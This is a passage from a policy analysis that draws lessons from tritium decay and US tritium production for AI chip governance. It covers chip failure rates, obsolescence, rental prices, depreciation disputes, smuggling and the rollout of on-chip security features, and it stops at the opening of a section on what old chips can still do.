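After further agreements and unilateral decisions, the government planned by August 1993 to cut the arsenal by about 75% from its 1988 level, according to GAO's *Nuclear Materials* (1993). The Energy Department calculated that its existing tritium would then last until 2012, after which it would need only about a quarter of the annual supply it had thought necessary in 1988. A quarter of the arsenal needs a quarter of the tritium, and a stock decays to a quarter of its size in two half-lives, or 24.6 years.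 Counting from 1988, that gives almost the same date. The 2012 date assumed that the department would use up its reserve. If it kept the reserve intact, it would need new tritium in 2007.

Three NRDC analysts, Cochran, Paine and Norris (1991), in *Awash in Tritium*, had already modeled how the size of the arsenal and the reserve would change the date. Their estimates of when production would have to resume were:

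| US arsenal | No reserve | Two-year reserve | Five-year reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 12,000 warheads from 2000 | 1999 | 1997 | 1994 |
| 6,200 warheads by 2010 | 2009 | 2007 | 2005 |
| 4,000 warheads by 2010 | 2014 | 2012 | 2010 |

The government required no reserve until 1990, when it adopted the five-year version. Cochran and colleagues accused the Energy Department of inserting the requirement to justify restarting its reactors early. The department described the reserve as protection against unforeseen production problems. Rezendes pointed out that, whatever the reason for it, a tritium reserve also decays and needs constant replenishment.

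The timing suggests that the tritium shortage did not force the cuts. GAO was already reporting in March 1991 that supplies would last several years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first START treaty that July, and Presidents Bush and Yeltsin agreed to much deeper cuts in June 1992. Worry about tritium may have influenced some earlier retirements, but the large cuts came with the end of the Cold War and removed the deadline set by tritium decay before it arrived.

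### Production resumes

Tritium from retired warheads could not supply the rest indefinitely, because it was decaying too. After considering a particle accelerator and several types of new reactor, the Energy Department chose to use existing power reactors, and in 1999 it made an agreement with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. In its Watts Bar 1 reactor, TVA replaced some of the burnable absorber rods, which absorb neutrons to help control the chain reaction, with rods containing lithium. These produced tritium while the reactor generated electricity. TVA loaded the first production batch in 2003, and a new plant at Savannah River began extracting the tritium in 2007.

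In 2010 TVA was irradiating 240 rods per 18-month fueling cycle, instead of the 1,160 originally planned. More tritium had leaked from the rods into the cooling water than engineers expected, so TVA limited the number of rods to stay within environmental rules. The extraction plant, which had cost nearly $500 million, sat essentially idle for nine months of the year. NNSA, the agency that maintains the warheads, was still meeting the arsenal's tritium needs from dismantled warheads and the few rods it had, without drawing on its reserve.

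GAO doubted that this could last. It reported that the cuts planned under the New START treaty were unlikely to reduce tritium needs by much, partly because the military might keep the withdrawn warheads in storage with their tritium still in them. That tritium would then not be available for other warheads.

The government has since expanded production. TVA's second reactor at the site, Watts Bar 2, began making tritium in November 2020. ExchangeMonitor's *Watts Bar 2 Tritium Production Less Than Expected in 2021* (2021) reported that the reactor would irradiate only a little more than half as many rods as hoped that fiscal year. NNSA's *Amended Record of Decision for the Production of Tritium* (2023) noted that TVA was considering more rods at Watts Bar. Federal regulators raised the rod limit for both reactors in April 2024, according to the campaign group SRS Watch.

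Fuel may now be a tighter long-term constraint than the rods. The uranium has to be free of foreign restrictions that limit it to peaceful use, and the United States has not been able to enrich any that qualifies since 2013. It relies on a finite inventory, which NNSA expects to last until the 2040s, according to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026). This fuel is made by diluting old HEU, so the country is using a material that hardly decays to help replace its quickly decaying tritium. NNSA is pursuing three enrichment projects to supply tritium production and naval reactors in the longer term, and it estimates they will cost about $140 billion through 2105.

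### Could a tritium halt still set a deadline?

A decaying input sets a firm deadline only if its owner cannot reuse old stock, reduce its needs or restart production. The United States got through the 1990s by reusing old stock and shrinking its arsenal, and it restarted production before those options ran out.

A treaty would change only part of this. Governments could still move tritium from retired warheads into others, and a shrinking arsenal would be the point of the agreement. The treaty would have to prevent new production, and its success would depend partly on how quickly a government could resume. In 1993 the Energy Department estimated that a new reactor or accelerator would take 12 to 15 years to deliver tritium, but that in an emergency it could adapt an existing power reactor within 5. A five-year reserve would roughly cover the wait for an adapted reactor. The United States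 could probably resume production faster today because it already has two reactors equipped for the work.

An essay published by SIPRI in 2020 revived the idea as a "tritium cut-off treaty". It suggests that 75% of the weapons that use tritium could be gone after 25 years if each country starts with only as much tritium as its weapons need. A country with four times that amount could keep its whole arsenal for almost 25 years. The essay also lists as an advantage that governments could watch the treaty work and withdraw if dissatisfied. That option might persuade more of them to join, but it would also weaken the deadline, particularly for a country that had kept its reactors ready to make more tritium.

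Inspection looks more manageable than it did in 1989, at least for declared sites. Kalinowski and Colschen (1994), in *International Control of Tritium to Prevent Horizontal Proliferation*, proposed a system to monitor every civilian facility that makes or uses tritium. SIPRI's essay proposes that the IAEA do similar work and that tritium detectors be added to the air-sampling network used to detect nuclear tests. It describes India and Pakistan as the hardest states to bring in. Some of their weapons may not use tritium, and halting tritium production would not reduce the number of those weapons.

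## How fast do AI chips wear out and lose value?

Most AI chips probably keep working for at least five or six years, but much better ones go on sale long before then. An old chip's value depends on both its age and how scarce computing power is. In 2026, a shortage raised the rental price of chips that had been on the market for four years.

### Faults in large clusters

The most widely quoted failure data come from Meta, which used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips to train the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In 54 days, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times, about once every three hours. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* attributes 148 of the interruptions to GPU failures and another 72 to faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

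Shilov turned these 220 faults into an annual failure rate of about 9%. They amount to 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, and a year contains almost seven such periods. At that rate, about 27% of the chips would fail within three years. *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, by the research group Epoch AI, assumes an even higher rate of about one failure per H100 every 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years. Dividing the total running time of Meta's chips by all 419 interruptions, including those unrelated to GPUs, gives roughly the same figure.

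The chips in a large training job work in lockstep, so when one stops, the others have to wait until the job restarts from its last saved copy. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate from Meta's data that a job on that many chips fails every 18 minutes. Recovery took up to 10 minutes, which left 44% of the time for training. Meta raised this to 80% by restarting only the affected group of chips while the others carried on.

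One failure every 18 minutes adds up to about 29,000 a year, which would eliminate 29% of the cluster if each failure destroyed a chip. But many failures have causes outside the chips. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, Meta recorded 678 interruptions, of which high-bandwidth memory caused 155 and faulty GPU computation only 50. Software bugs, maintenance, network equipment and storage drives together caused 156. Faulty computation was once the leading cause, and Salpekar and colleagues attribute the improvement to fixes for particular faults and quicker isolation of faulty GPUs.

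### Why a fault is not a dead chip

Even a fault inside the GPU often leaves it usable. For example, if part of the memory returns an error that the chip cannot correct, the chip can shut down the program using it, block off the bad section and keep using the rest. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) calls this a "hardware-operable failure", meaning that training can resume on the same machines without a reset, repair or replacement. The paper cites two very different estimates of how common such failures are. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, while a study of a 256-GPU cluster found that restarts could resolve 73%. A reset or repair would have fixed some of the remaining failures, so not all of them permanently disabled a chip.

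Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) shows that an annualized fault rate can be misleading. Lablup helped run a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips, a newer model than the H100, and recorded 17 failures in 55 days during 2025. The GPU's driver reported an error code in ten of them. Nvidia's instructions were to restart the program in two of these cases, reset the GPU in six, and reboot the server in two. By Shilov's method, ten errors among 504 chips would mean a failure rate of 13% a year, but Nvidia's instructions didn't call for replacing the chip in any of the ten cases.

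Some servers still have problems after a reboot. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a training job. Operators repeatedly excluded two of the three because they had become slow. One slow server delays all the others in a job that runs in lockstep, but it may still be good enough for smaller jobs. Chips that make undetected arithmetic errors are harder to reuse. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by such errors and related numerical problems to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days.

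Memory can also wear out gradually without anyone noticing at first. The H100 and its predecessor, the A100, contain spare rows of memory. When a row goes bad, the chip switches to a spare. Once a section of memory has no spares left, the switch fails, and engineers replace GPUs that report this error repeatedly. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 GPUs on a University of Illinois supercomputer over two and a half years and found that its GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how many chips died, because a server counts as available again once its chip is replaced.

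Newer chips may be less reliable than older ones. Cui and colleagues, who mainly studied the A100 and the less powerful A40, found memory over 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU. But at Meta, memory on newer chips was the leading cause of interruptions. Kim and colleagues cite another study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s, possibly because each H100 had more than twice as much memory.

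### How many chips fail for good

An anonymous Google architect, whom Shilov quotes secondhand, said that heavily used GPUs last one to two years, or three at most. The architect gave no failure data, but the claim has spread widely. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces it to what looks like a paid interview for investors, in which the architect had an incentive to sound confident.

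Better evidence comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* analyzes more than 100,000 years of combined running time on Titan's 18,688 GPUs and finds that their reliability depended on how well they shed heat. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, so the lowest GPUs stayed coolest. According to Goedecke's reading of the study, more than 95% of the GPUs in the bottom cages survived for three years. After six years, survival in those cages ranged from above 90% in the coolest positions to a little over 60% in the warmest. Survival was lower in the cages higher up.

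If failures were spread evenly over the years, these survival rates imply that between about 2% and 8% of well-cooled chips failed permanently each year. Tritium decays at a similar rate, 5.5% a year. But Titan's GPUs were much older designs than H100-class chips, which can draw 700 watts or more and turn nearly all of it into heat. Titan's owners also had to rework its GPUs three times, twice because of the mechanical assembly and once because of the circuit boards. An owner cut off from the manufacturer might find such repairs much harder.

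Goedecke collects evidence about more recent chips. Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia started making in 2020. Google has said that some of its own AI chips were still running at full load after eight years. Both companies sell computing time and have reasons to make their hardware sound durable, and they may have replaced individual chips. Still, their statements are hard to reconcile with a maximum life of three years.

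### How quickly newer chips overtake old ones

AI chips become obsolete much faster than they wear out. Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The uncertainty range is 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling time of 2.3 to 1.4 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave the same central estimate in November 2026, although the underlying sales figures end in 2025.

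AI chips' performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and the later GB300. By Epoch's figures, a GB300 delivers about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. A chip that looked competitive in early 2024 could therefore look expensive by the end of 2025, even if it still worked as well as before.

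Energy efficiency has improved almost as fast. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that computation per watt on leading chips doubles roughly every two years. This matters most to operators who cannot get more power.

These trends use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, and the gap between older and newer chips can be much wider in practice. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* tested chips on long AI agent tasks with many steps and a lot of text. Nvidia's B300 delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, partly because the newer chip was allowed to store numbers in 4 bits instead of 8. Nvidia reports that the GB300 can serve 61,400 agents per megawatt on a similar benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 2,600 for the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory.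 Nvidia has an interest in making its newest product look good, but even half that gap would be far larger than the general trend suggests.

Another measure of obsolescence is how long leading developers keep using a chip. Epoch AI looked at models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Five chip designs were no longer being used for such models. The last such model trained on each came out between 2.3 and 4.5 years after the chip's release, with a median of 3.9 years. The chips still worked, but their owners had moved on because they could buy better ones.

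### When it pays to replace a working chip

Suppose an operator has a building with one megawatt of power and no prospect of getting more. The building holds 1,000 old chips, each drawing 1 kilowatt including cooling. Each chip rents for $2 an hour and uses 10 cents' worth of electricity in that time, so the building earns $1,900 an hour after paying for electricity.

Now a new chip comes out that draws twice as much power and does five times as much work, which is roughly how Goedecke compares the Blackwell-generation B100 with the A100. The building has power for only 500 of them. If customers pay the same price for the same work, each new chip earns $10 an hour and uses 20 cents' worth of electricity. The building then earns $4,900 an hour after electricity, which is $3,000 more than before, or about $26 million more a year. If the new chips cost $50,000 each, including their servers,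 the operator recovers the $25 million in just under a year, so it makes sense to replace 1,000 chips that still work.

If power were plentiful, the operator could put the new chips in another building and keep the old ones, since each still earns $1.90 an hour more than its electricity costs. The rent would have to fall to about 10 cents an hour before electricity alone made the old chips unprofitable, or to somewhat more than that if staff and maintenance are included. In this example, the operator retires the old chips because the new ones need their power. If nobody will sell the operator new chips, it no longer has that reason to retire the old ones and keeps them.

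New chips could also lower the price of computing work. If the price fell by 80%, an old chip would earn only 40 cents an hour, but that would still cover its electricity. The operator would also have less reason to buy new chips, because they would add only $600 an hour to the building's income instead of $3,000, and the purchase would take almost five years to pay off.

### Rents and prices up to late 2026

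Nvidia released the H100 in September 2022. Epoch puts the price of a new H100 at about $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, a mild decline given that newer chips were overtaking it. Rental prices fell much faster. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour at the peak and $2.10 by December 17, 2025. An A100 rented for $1.35 an hour on that date, more than five years after Nvidia started making it.

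Princeton CITP concluded that rental prices had fallen to little more than operating costs. It also predicted that once Blackwell chips were available in large numbers, the H100 would become uneconomical at any price in data centers short of power.

For a few months, rental prices seemed to support this view. According to 华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026), a Chinese report on data from the investment firm a16z, rents for most GPUs hit a low in the first quarter of 2026, when the H100 was about 23% cheaper than at the start of the year. They rebounded strongly in April and May. According to 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), by June the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, and cloud companies had sold out of on-demand GPUs. Buyers who ordered 1,000 new GPUs faced a wait of 12 to 15 months.

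The price of renting an H100 rose from $2.69 an hour to $3.28 in the month to September 7, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Companies that could not get enough of the latest chips had apparently turned to older ones. At $3.28 an hour, an H100 rented out continuously brings in almost $29,000 a year, which is more than a new one cost in 2025. The owner must also pay for the server, the building, power and staff.

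H100 rental prices varied widely by day and method of measurement. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate at $3.53 an hour, while customers were actually paying $2.74, about 30% above the December 2025 price. On November 22, 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported that H100 rents had risen by nearly 60% in a year, while Nvidia's shares had lost almost half their value since October.

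The H100 was still becoming obsolete even as its rent rose. According to 华商网, rents for two newer chips, the H200 and B200, rose 143% and 111% respectively from January to October. The shortage had raised the price of all computing power, and customers were paying an even larger premium for better hardware.

It is less clear how long such prices can last. One analysis cited by 星島日報 attributes the rise partly to tighter credit rather than to demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. But H100 and H200 rents rose again in the week to November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The events of 2026 show that an H100 does not always lose nearly all its value within three years, but they do not show what it would be worth in a glut.

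Much older chips also still sell. Some buyers link several of Nvidia's V100s, the predecessor to the A100, to run medium-sized language models. Second-hand V100s with more memory sell for about $200 more.

### The dispute over accounting lives

The depreciation a company records each year depends on how long it expects its chips to be useful. If it spends $60 billion on chips and assumes six years, it records $10 billion a year. If it assumes three, it records $20 billion a year and reports lower profits at first.

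The large cloud companies generally assume a useful life of five or six years, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. Amazon raised its estimate for servers from three years to four in January 2020, as SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) recounts, and later to six. In 2025 it cut the estimate for some AI hardware back to five, citing the faster pace of technology, and did not suggest that the machines were breaking sooner.

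In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, accused the industry of stretching these lives to inflate its profits. He thought the chips would be obsolete in two or three years and estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* had similarly given chips a useful life of one to three years, mainly because technology moves so fast.

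Nvidia replied that old chips move on to less demanding work. A chip might spend its first years training leading models, then run finished models for customers, and end up doing general scientific computing. This could justify a useful life of five or six years even if the chip can compete in the largest training runs for only one or two. Princeton CITP accepted this reasoning but doubted that there were enough buyers for chips at the later stages. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-center products a year, and many of the companies able to house used chips were already trying to rent out chips of their own.

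Blockworks cites a report by the analyst Azeem Azhar which found that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $21 billion of recorded depreciation. This is a weaker defense than it looks, because the $21 billion depends on the assumed lives that Burry disputes. If companies halved those lives, their depreciation would roughly double and exceed the revenue. The total also mixes old chips with new ones, and revenue has to cover electricity and staff too.

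Rents are more direct evidence because they show what customers will pay for chips of a particular age. They indicate that Burry's figure of two or three years is too short for the H100, which rented for more in its fourth year than at the end of its third. The H100 design will not be six years old until September 2028, and most of the chips were made well after its launch, so nobody yet knows whether the companies are right to assume longer lives. A company could be right about the average life of its chips and still lose money on them if a surplus drove rents down just when its largest purchases were midway through their lives.

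### What aging does to an owner who cannot buy more

Wear, obsolescence and loss of value affect such an owner in different ways. The wear figures assume good cooling and a constant rate of loss.

| Kind of aging | Range | Effect on an owner who cannot buy new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Wear | About 2% to 8% of chips fail for good each year | Between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the chips still work after five years |
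| Obsolescence | Performance per dollar doubles every 1.4 to 2.3 years; use in the largest training runs ends after 2.3 to 4.5 years | The same chips do the same work, but rivals get more for their money |
| Loss of market value | Critics expect useful lives of 1 to 3 years, companies assume 5 or 6; H100 rents fell by about three-quarters, then partly recovered | Little direct effect, unless the owner wants to sell or borrow against the chips |

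Wear matters most if a government wants to reduce an adversary's total computing power, while obsolescence matters more if it wants to stay ahead, as the current American rules intend. Better algorithms complicate both aims because they let old chips do more.

Accounting lives are a poor guide to either aim. Operators in an embargoed country would have good reason to keep hardware that an American cloud company would replace, and they could run it less intensively to make it last. How much longer it would last is uncertain, because even the oldest H100s have been in use for only about four years, and nobody has published a survival study of them like the one for Titan.

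## Why would fast hardware turnover make supply control easier?

Export controls are too late once a state has enough plutonium for a weapon. An AI developer can use a shipment of chips for years, but it has to keep buying new ones to stay competitive, and only a few companies make the best chips. This should give governments a chance to recover from mistakes, because chips that slipped through would wear out or become outdated. A new rule would also soon cover most of the world's chips, because most would have been sold after it took effect. The arithmetic partly supports this argument, which depends much more on growing sales than on chips wearing out.

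### Who makes the argument

Several proposals for international AI agreements rely on hardware turnover, though they usually mention it only briefly. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips regularly save snapshots of the models they are training, so that inspectors could later check for forbidden training runs. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to modify or even find them. Shavit thought the importance of these older chips might "gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the long trend of improvement in computer chips.

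Under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another, but the draft makes no such promise for chipmaking equipment. The draft explains that a chip sale affects a country's AI capacity only briefly, because chips typically have a life cycle of a few years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, but it also argues that turnover should make chips easier to secure over time, which it can't do for uranium. Each new generation of chips can carry better security features, so the secure share of the total rises as owners replace old ones.

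Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, includes the concentrated chip supply chain among the main differences between verifying nuclear and AI agreements, but not the short life of chips. Baker does use chips' short life elsewhere, to address the risk that an owner could claim to have melted down old chips and secretly keep them. A treaty might require the chips to be stored until they are obsolete before they are destroyed. This rule would be pointless for plutonium, which would be just as useful after storage.

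Turnover helps regulators only if they can watch new chips more easily than old ones. Barnett, in *The Closing Window* (2026), thinks new chips are much easier to watch because so few factories make them. In 2023 Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips efficient enough for AI training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every new AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a controlled data center. If owners never needed new chips, such a system would cover only a small share of existing chips.

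### What happens to a steady leak

If smugglers obtain L chips a year and a fraction d of their working chips fails each year, their stock grows until yearly failures equal yearly supply, at L/d chips. At an illustrative loss rate of 9% a year, that is about 11 years' worth of leaks, so smugglers who get 10,000 chips a year would never have more than about 111,000 that work. Plutonium-239 loses only about 0.003% a year, so a stockpile fed by a steady leak would level off at about 35,000 years' worth, which in practice means it keeps growing for as long as the leak continues.

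Chip failures put a ceiling on how many working chips smugglers can accumulate, but they have little effect over the few years that matter most to AI policy. After n years, the smugglers have (L/d) × (1 − (1 − d)^n) working chips. In the example, they have about 42,000 after five years and 68,000 after ten, compared with 50,000 and 100,000 if no chip ever failed. Even these figures probably overstate the effect, because only 2% to 8% of well-cooled chips seem to fail permanently each year, judging by the Titan supercomputer's records. At 2%, the ceiling would be 50 years' worth of leaks, and the smugglers would still have 91,000 working chips after ten years.

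The result also changes if the leak grows. When world sales are rising quickly, smugglers may well divert a steady share of sales instead of a steady number of chips. If they always get 1% of sales, their stock grows as fast as everyone else's instead of leveling off. They hold 1% of the world's working chips however quickly chips fail, as long as theirs fail at the same rate as other people's.

If the amount smuggled each year stays constant while world sales keep growing, the smugglers' share of the world's computing power shrinks. If sales stop growing, that share settles at the yearly amount smuggled divided by yearly sales. The loss rate doesn't affect this share, because lawful owners lose chips too. Wear therefore limits how many chips smugglers can have but doesn't reduce their share of computing power.

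Growth in the world's stock of computing power makes a smuggler need far more new chips than hardware failures do. At a 9% annual failure rate, a smuggler with 100,000 chips needs 9,000 new ones a year as replacements. To also keep pace with a world stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, the smuggler would need new chips with the computing power of about 159,000 old ones in the first year, and more each year after that.

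### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

If sales of computing power have always grown by a factor of g each year, the total ever sold has grown by the same factor. The total t years ago was therefore g^(−t) times today's total. If nobody has retired any chips, g^(−t) is also the share of today's stock that is more than t years old.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 40% of the stock is more than one year old, 16% is more than two years old and 6% is more than three. Half of it is less than about nine months old. These shares measure computing power, so a new chip counts for more than an old one. They are consistent with Epoch's finding in November that the world's total had grown 2.6-fold in a year, so about 38% of it was more than a year old.

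Chip failures change these shares only slightly. If 9% of chips fail each year, the share of chips more than two years old falls from 16% to 13%, and the share more than three years old falls from 6% to 5%. The world's stock of AI chips is young mainly because companies keep adding to it.

Growth has already slowed once, from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, which also sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If sales had always grown only 1.5-fold a year, 44% of the stock would be more than two years old and 30% more than three. If sales had never grown, chips would be replaced only as they wore out. At a 9% annual loss rate, about 83% of the stock would then be more than two years old and 75% more than three.

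A regulator is more likely to face a slowdown after years of rapid growth. The table, which ignores wear, shows how much of the world's computing power would predate a new rule if sales had grown 2.5-fold a year until the rule took effect.

| Sales after the rule takes effect | Old share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time until the old share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
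| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 40% | 16% | 6% | 1% | 2.5 years |
| Grow 1.5-fold a year | 47% | 26% | 16% | 6% | 4 years |
| Stay flat | 52% | 35% | 27% | 18% | 10 years |
| Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Never |

The bottom row matters because some of the same proposals include a halt to chipmaking. *How to Catch a GPU* treats it as a last resort, and the draft treaty suggests it if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. A halt would stop new chips from leaking, but there would also be no new chips to outnumber the old ones. Like a cutoff in fissile material production, it would leave the existing stock in place, although the chips would wear out over time.

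World totals can also mislead about a particular country. If export controls stop a country from buying new chips, its stock ages while other countries' stocks get newer. Rules attached to new chips mostly apply to countries that are still allowed to buy them.

Old chips can also become a smaller share of all computing power without becoming fewer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that all AI chips sold had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. After three more years of 2.5-fold annual growth, those chips would provide only 6% of the total, but any that hadn't worn out would still exist. One in a thousand of them would equal 15,000 H100s, and Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. This is why Barnett worries about the absolute number of untracked chips, even if most of the total is easy to track, and thinks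 that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. The strength of the turnover argument therefore depends on what old chips can still do.

### How long new security features would take to spread

Governments could use turnover to build controls into the chips. A chip could work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes this as precise enough to tell whether the chip is in the right country. A chip could also require an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time, and stop working without a valid one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes licences enforced by hardware as still needing research and development.

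An operating licence would disable diverted chips sooner than wear does. If every diverted chip lost its licence within a year and smugglers could not defeat the lock, they would never have more than about one year's worth of working chips, instead of 11 years' worth. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that many chips already have some of the necessary parts, but that companies did not typically design them to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make them secure enough.

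*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that the whole rollout would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to build the features into all the leading chip designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on Epoch AI's data on Nvidia chips, for the new generation to make the old one useless for frontier AI development. They note that the rollout would take longer if the growth of computing power slowed.

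The growth formula gives a similar answer. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and every chip sold after a certain date has the features, those chips make up half of the world's computing power after nine months and 90% after two and a half years. Design work adds one to four years, for a total of 3.5 to 6.5 years, so work that began in December 2026 would reach the 90% mark between mid-2030 and mid-2033. If sales stopped growing on the day the first of these chips shipped, reaching 90% would take about 11 to 14 years, including design work.

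A real changeover would probably be less abrupt. Nvidia was still selling H200-generation chips in October 2026, four years after it released the H100, a chip of the same generation. Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that older generations tended to fall below half of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips about four years after their introduction. That total was then growing about 2.3-fold a year. A legal requirement could speed up the changeover by ending sales of chips without the features. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the countries where companies make all the latest chips agree on such requirements. CNAS points out that only a few allied countries would have to coordinate.

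*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the longer security features take to arrive, the more chips there will be without them. At current growth, the stock of chips without them would become 2.5 times as large during one year of design work and 39 times as large during four. Once secure chips went on sale, they would overtake the old stock equally quickly after either delay, but the longer delay would leave a far larger supply for a country that wanted chips without the features.

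Changes to firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, could come sooner because they don't require new hardware. CNAS suggests starting with updates that put a simple operating licence on exported chips. Petrie and Aarne describe a common way around such measures, in which an attacker disturbs the voltage just as the chip checks that its firmware is genuine. Someone who already has a smuggled chip would also have no reason to install the update.

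Another option is to attach new security hardware to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne think this may be especially important for countries that are not allowed to buy the newest Nvidia chips, since turnover would not bring them secure chips. But an owner may find it easier to disconnect an added part than one inside the chip.

Every estimate of this kind assumes that the first secure generation works. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that on-chip mechanisms will have design flaws that can't be repaired, unless governments and companies make a major effort that could include replacing millions of chips. If attackers found such a flaw two years after launch, most of the world's computing power would have it, and the rollout would have to start again with the next design. Shavit argues for starting early partly because security features often take several attempts to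 get right.

### More purchases also mean more chances to divert

When buyers have to replace their chips every few years, sellers get repeated chances to refuse them, but smugglers also get repeated chances to succeed. If each shipment independently has a 5% chance of being diverted, the chance that at least one of 20 is diverted is 64%. One diverted shipment of plutonium could be enough for a weapon, while one diverted shipment of chips is rarely decisive. Chip regulators can therefore tolerate more mistakes, although they have to keep looking for them indefinitely.

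Smugglers have been using these opportunities. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Each new purchase also gives customers a chance to change supplier. CNAS warned that far-reaching export controls could push other countries to build supply chains without American companies. China has restricted H200 imports with a similar aim. Turnover gives the seller power only while the buyer has no other supplier, and a buyer who might be refused next time has good reason to develop one.

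Hardware turnover also makes continual work for regulators. Officials have to keep deciding which chips are powerful enough to restrict, as the American government did again in January 2026, whereas the 8 kilograms of plutonium that inspectors treat as enough for a first weapon will still be enough in 2050. Shavit's system would need an international register of who owns each chip, and someone would have to update it whenever an owner sold or damaged one. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for more enforcement officers to check that chips are where their owners say they are, and for officials to verify the disposal of chips declared broken or obsolete so that nobody quietly resells them. With faster turnover, officials would have more chips to check, both when they enter service and when they are discarded.

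The number of inspections needed may be manageable. Both Shavit and Baker would have inspectors check a random sample of the chips on the register. If M of N registered chips are missing, inspectors need to check about 2.3 × N/M chips for a 90% chance of noticing. With 15 million chips, of which 10,000 are missing, they would need to check about 3,500. Even with 2.5 billion AI chips in the world, Baker calculates that 58,000 checks a year would be enough to catch a violation involving 100,000 chips, and 580,000 would be enough for one involving 10,000. For comparison, Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its inventories, and it also verifies 25,000 seals.

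But the number of checks rises with the number of chips, so inspectors would need more resources each year to keep the same chance of detecting the same theft. Sampling from a register also cannot reveal chips that were never on it. To find those, inspectors would need other evidence, such as satellite images, purchases of data center equipment or tips from insiders.

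## Can old chips still do the work that controls are meant to prevent?

An old chip can still do everything it did when it was new, and better algorithms let it do more each year. A country that cannot buy new chips will fall further behind one that can, but it may still eventually reach a capability that other governments wanted to keep from it.

### Staying ahead of a rival or keeping everyone below a threshold

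A government can use chip controls to try to keep a rival's AI weaker than its own. It can also use them to try to keep anyone from building AI with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon.

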